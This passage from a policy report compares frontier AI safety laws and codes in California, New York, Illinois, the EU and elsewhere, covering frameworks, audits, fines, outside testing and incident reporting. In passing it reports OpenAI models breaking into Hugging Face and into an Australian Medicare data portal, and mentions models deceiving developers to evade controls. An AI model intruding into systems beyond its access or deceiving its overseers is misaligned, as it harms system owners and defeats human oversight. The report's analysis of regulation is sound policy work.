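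The developer still chooses most of what goes into its framework. The law requires it to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights, but does not set any of the thresholds or require a particular test. A developer that said it rarely used outside testers would seem to satisfy the clause on outside testing.

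New York may later go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules. Large developers must register with the regulator, which can consider requiring more reporting and publication. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

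The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's sales. New York's legislature originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million but cut both by 90% when it amended the act to resemble California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. In the two-developer game, these laws should make outsiders more likely to catch a breach, but the fine adds little to what the company loses. A public finding that the company broke the law might hurt it more than the fine, especially with investors and government customers.

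#### Incidents the laws may miss

The reporting duties are narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk.

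OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, but a month after the break-in it asked California to extend the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour such as breaking into computer systems. It also wants stronger security requirements throughout development.

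Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary. The revenue threshold would reduce this advantage if California kept it for the new rules.

#### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. From January 2028, each large developer must hire a qualified outside firm to check whether the developer followed the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the rule that it follow its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted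 documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work at the developer's premises.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. But an Illinois developer will still choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its commercial partner. The act also appears to let the developer redact the copy it gives the attorney general, so even the state may not see the full report.

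An Illinois auditor, like the accord's auditors, will mainly check whether a company follows its own rules, so a company that promises weak tests and carries them out should pass.

#### The accusation against OpenAI

An early dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without the framework's required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

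OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that OpenAI's tests and expert reviewers had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

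Under SB 53, a developer is not liable for a false statement that it made reasonably and in good faith, but the law makes no such exception for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The ambiguity in the wording of OpenAI's framework might therefore help the company defend its public statements more than its conduct. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, which would be easier if OpenAI had settled the wording before it released the model.

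California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed, so the accusation remains untested. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate. They can separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones, too. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. A company might argue that SB 53 obliges it to follow only the legal document. California could answer that the act defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing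 catastrophic risk, which would seem to cover the voluntary policy too.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Red-teaming is therefore a legal duty in the EU for the most powerful models. A model is classed as posing systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

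The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that do not must show the European Commission that they comply with the act in some other way. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. (A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).)

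Under the safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk in addition to the developer's own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

- the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process;
- the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

The second exception could matter because qualified testers are scarce, but a developer cannot simply claim that nobody suitable was available, since the code suggests a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 working days. After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow rules of good conduct. This form of safe harbour goes further than anything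 in the three American laws.

The public may see little of what signatories submit. They must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they must publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. By June 2026, Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but under these rules it could have given one to the AI Office privately.

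#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict access to the European market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

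The Commission may find it hard to use these powers widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Yicai reports that the Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on these models. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against a frontier developer by early December.

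### Proposals

Australia announced plans on 10 November 2026 for six duties on frontier developers that operate there. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that developers would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- permit independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
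- publish safety and security frameworks;
- follow standards as the government updates them.

The government plans to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties, but it has not said how large they would be or when it will introduce a bill. It announced the plan alongside a review of how an OpenAI model got into a Medicare data portal in June. The review separately recommended considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm.

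In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI backs, would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Rubio-Licht argues that evaluators also need leverage, so that a developer must fix or withhold a model that fails. EconoTimes reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills on AI testing and liability. A federal law could also override state rules, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where that happens.

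In September a British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international agreement on principles first.

### What the law leaves to the companies

Legislators have mostly written promises to disclose into law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, report their test results and tell the state about the most serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect staff who report serious dangers, which few of the voluntary commitments did. American law requires less when it comes to outside testing. California and New York require developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and Illinois will require an audit of compliance but no independent test of the model.

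The Seoul promise not to release a model if its risks stay above a threshold has been harder to turn into law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments removed it.

The EU's code comes closest to being binding. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as withholding it from the market. They set their own definition of acceptable, as they did at Seoul, but the AI Office can now examine their reasoning and order changes.

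State law can also indirectly enforce a developer's promise to hold back a model, if the promise is in the framework the developer has to follow. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development at its "Critical" level, so continuing without them might have violated California's SB 53. But SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
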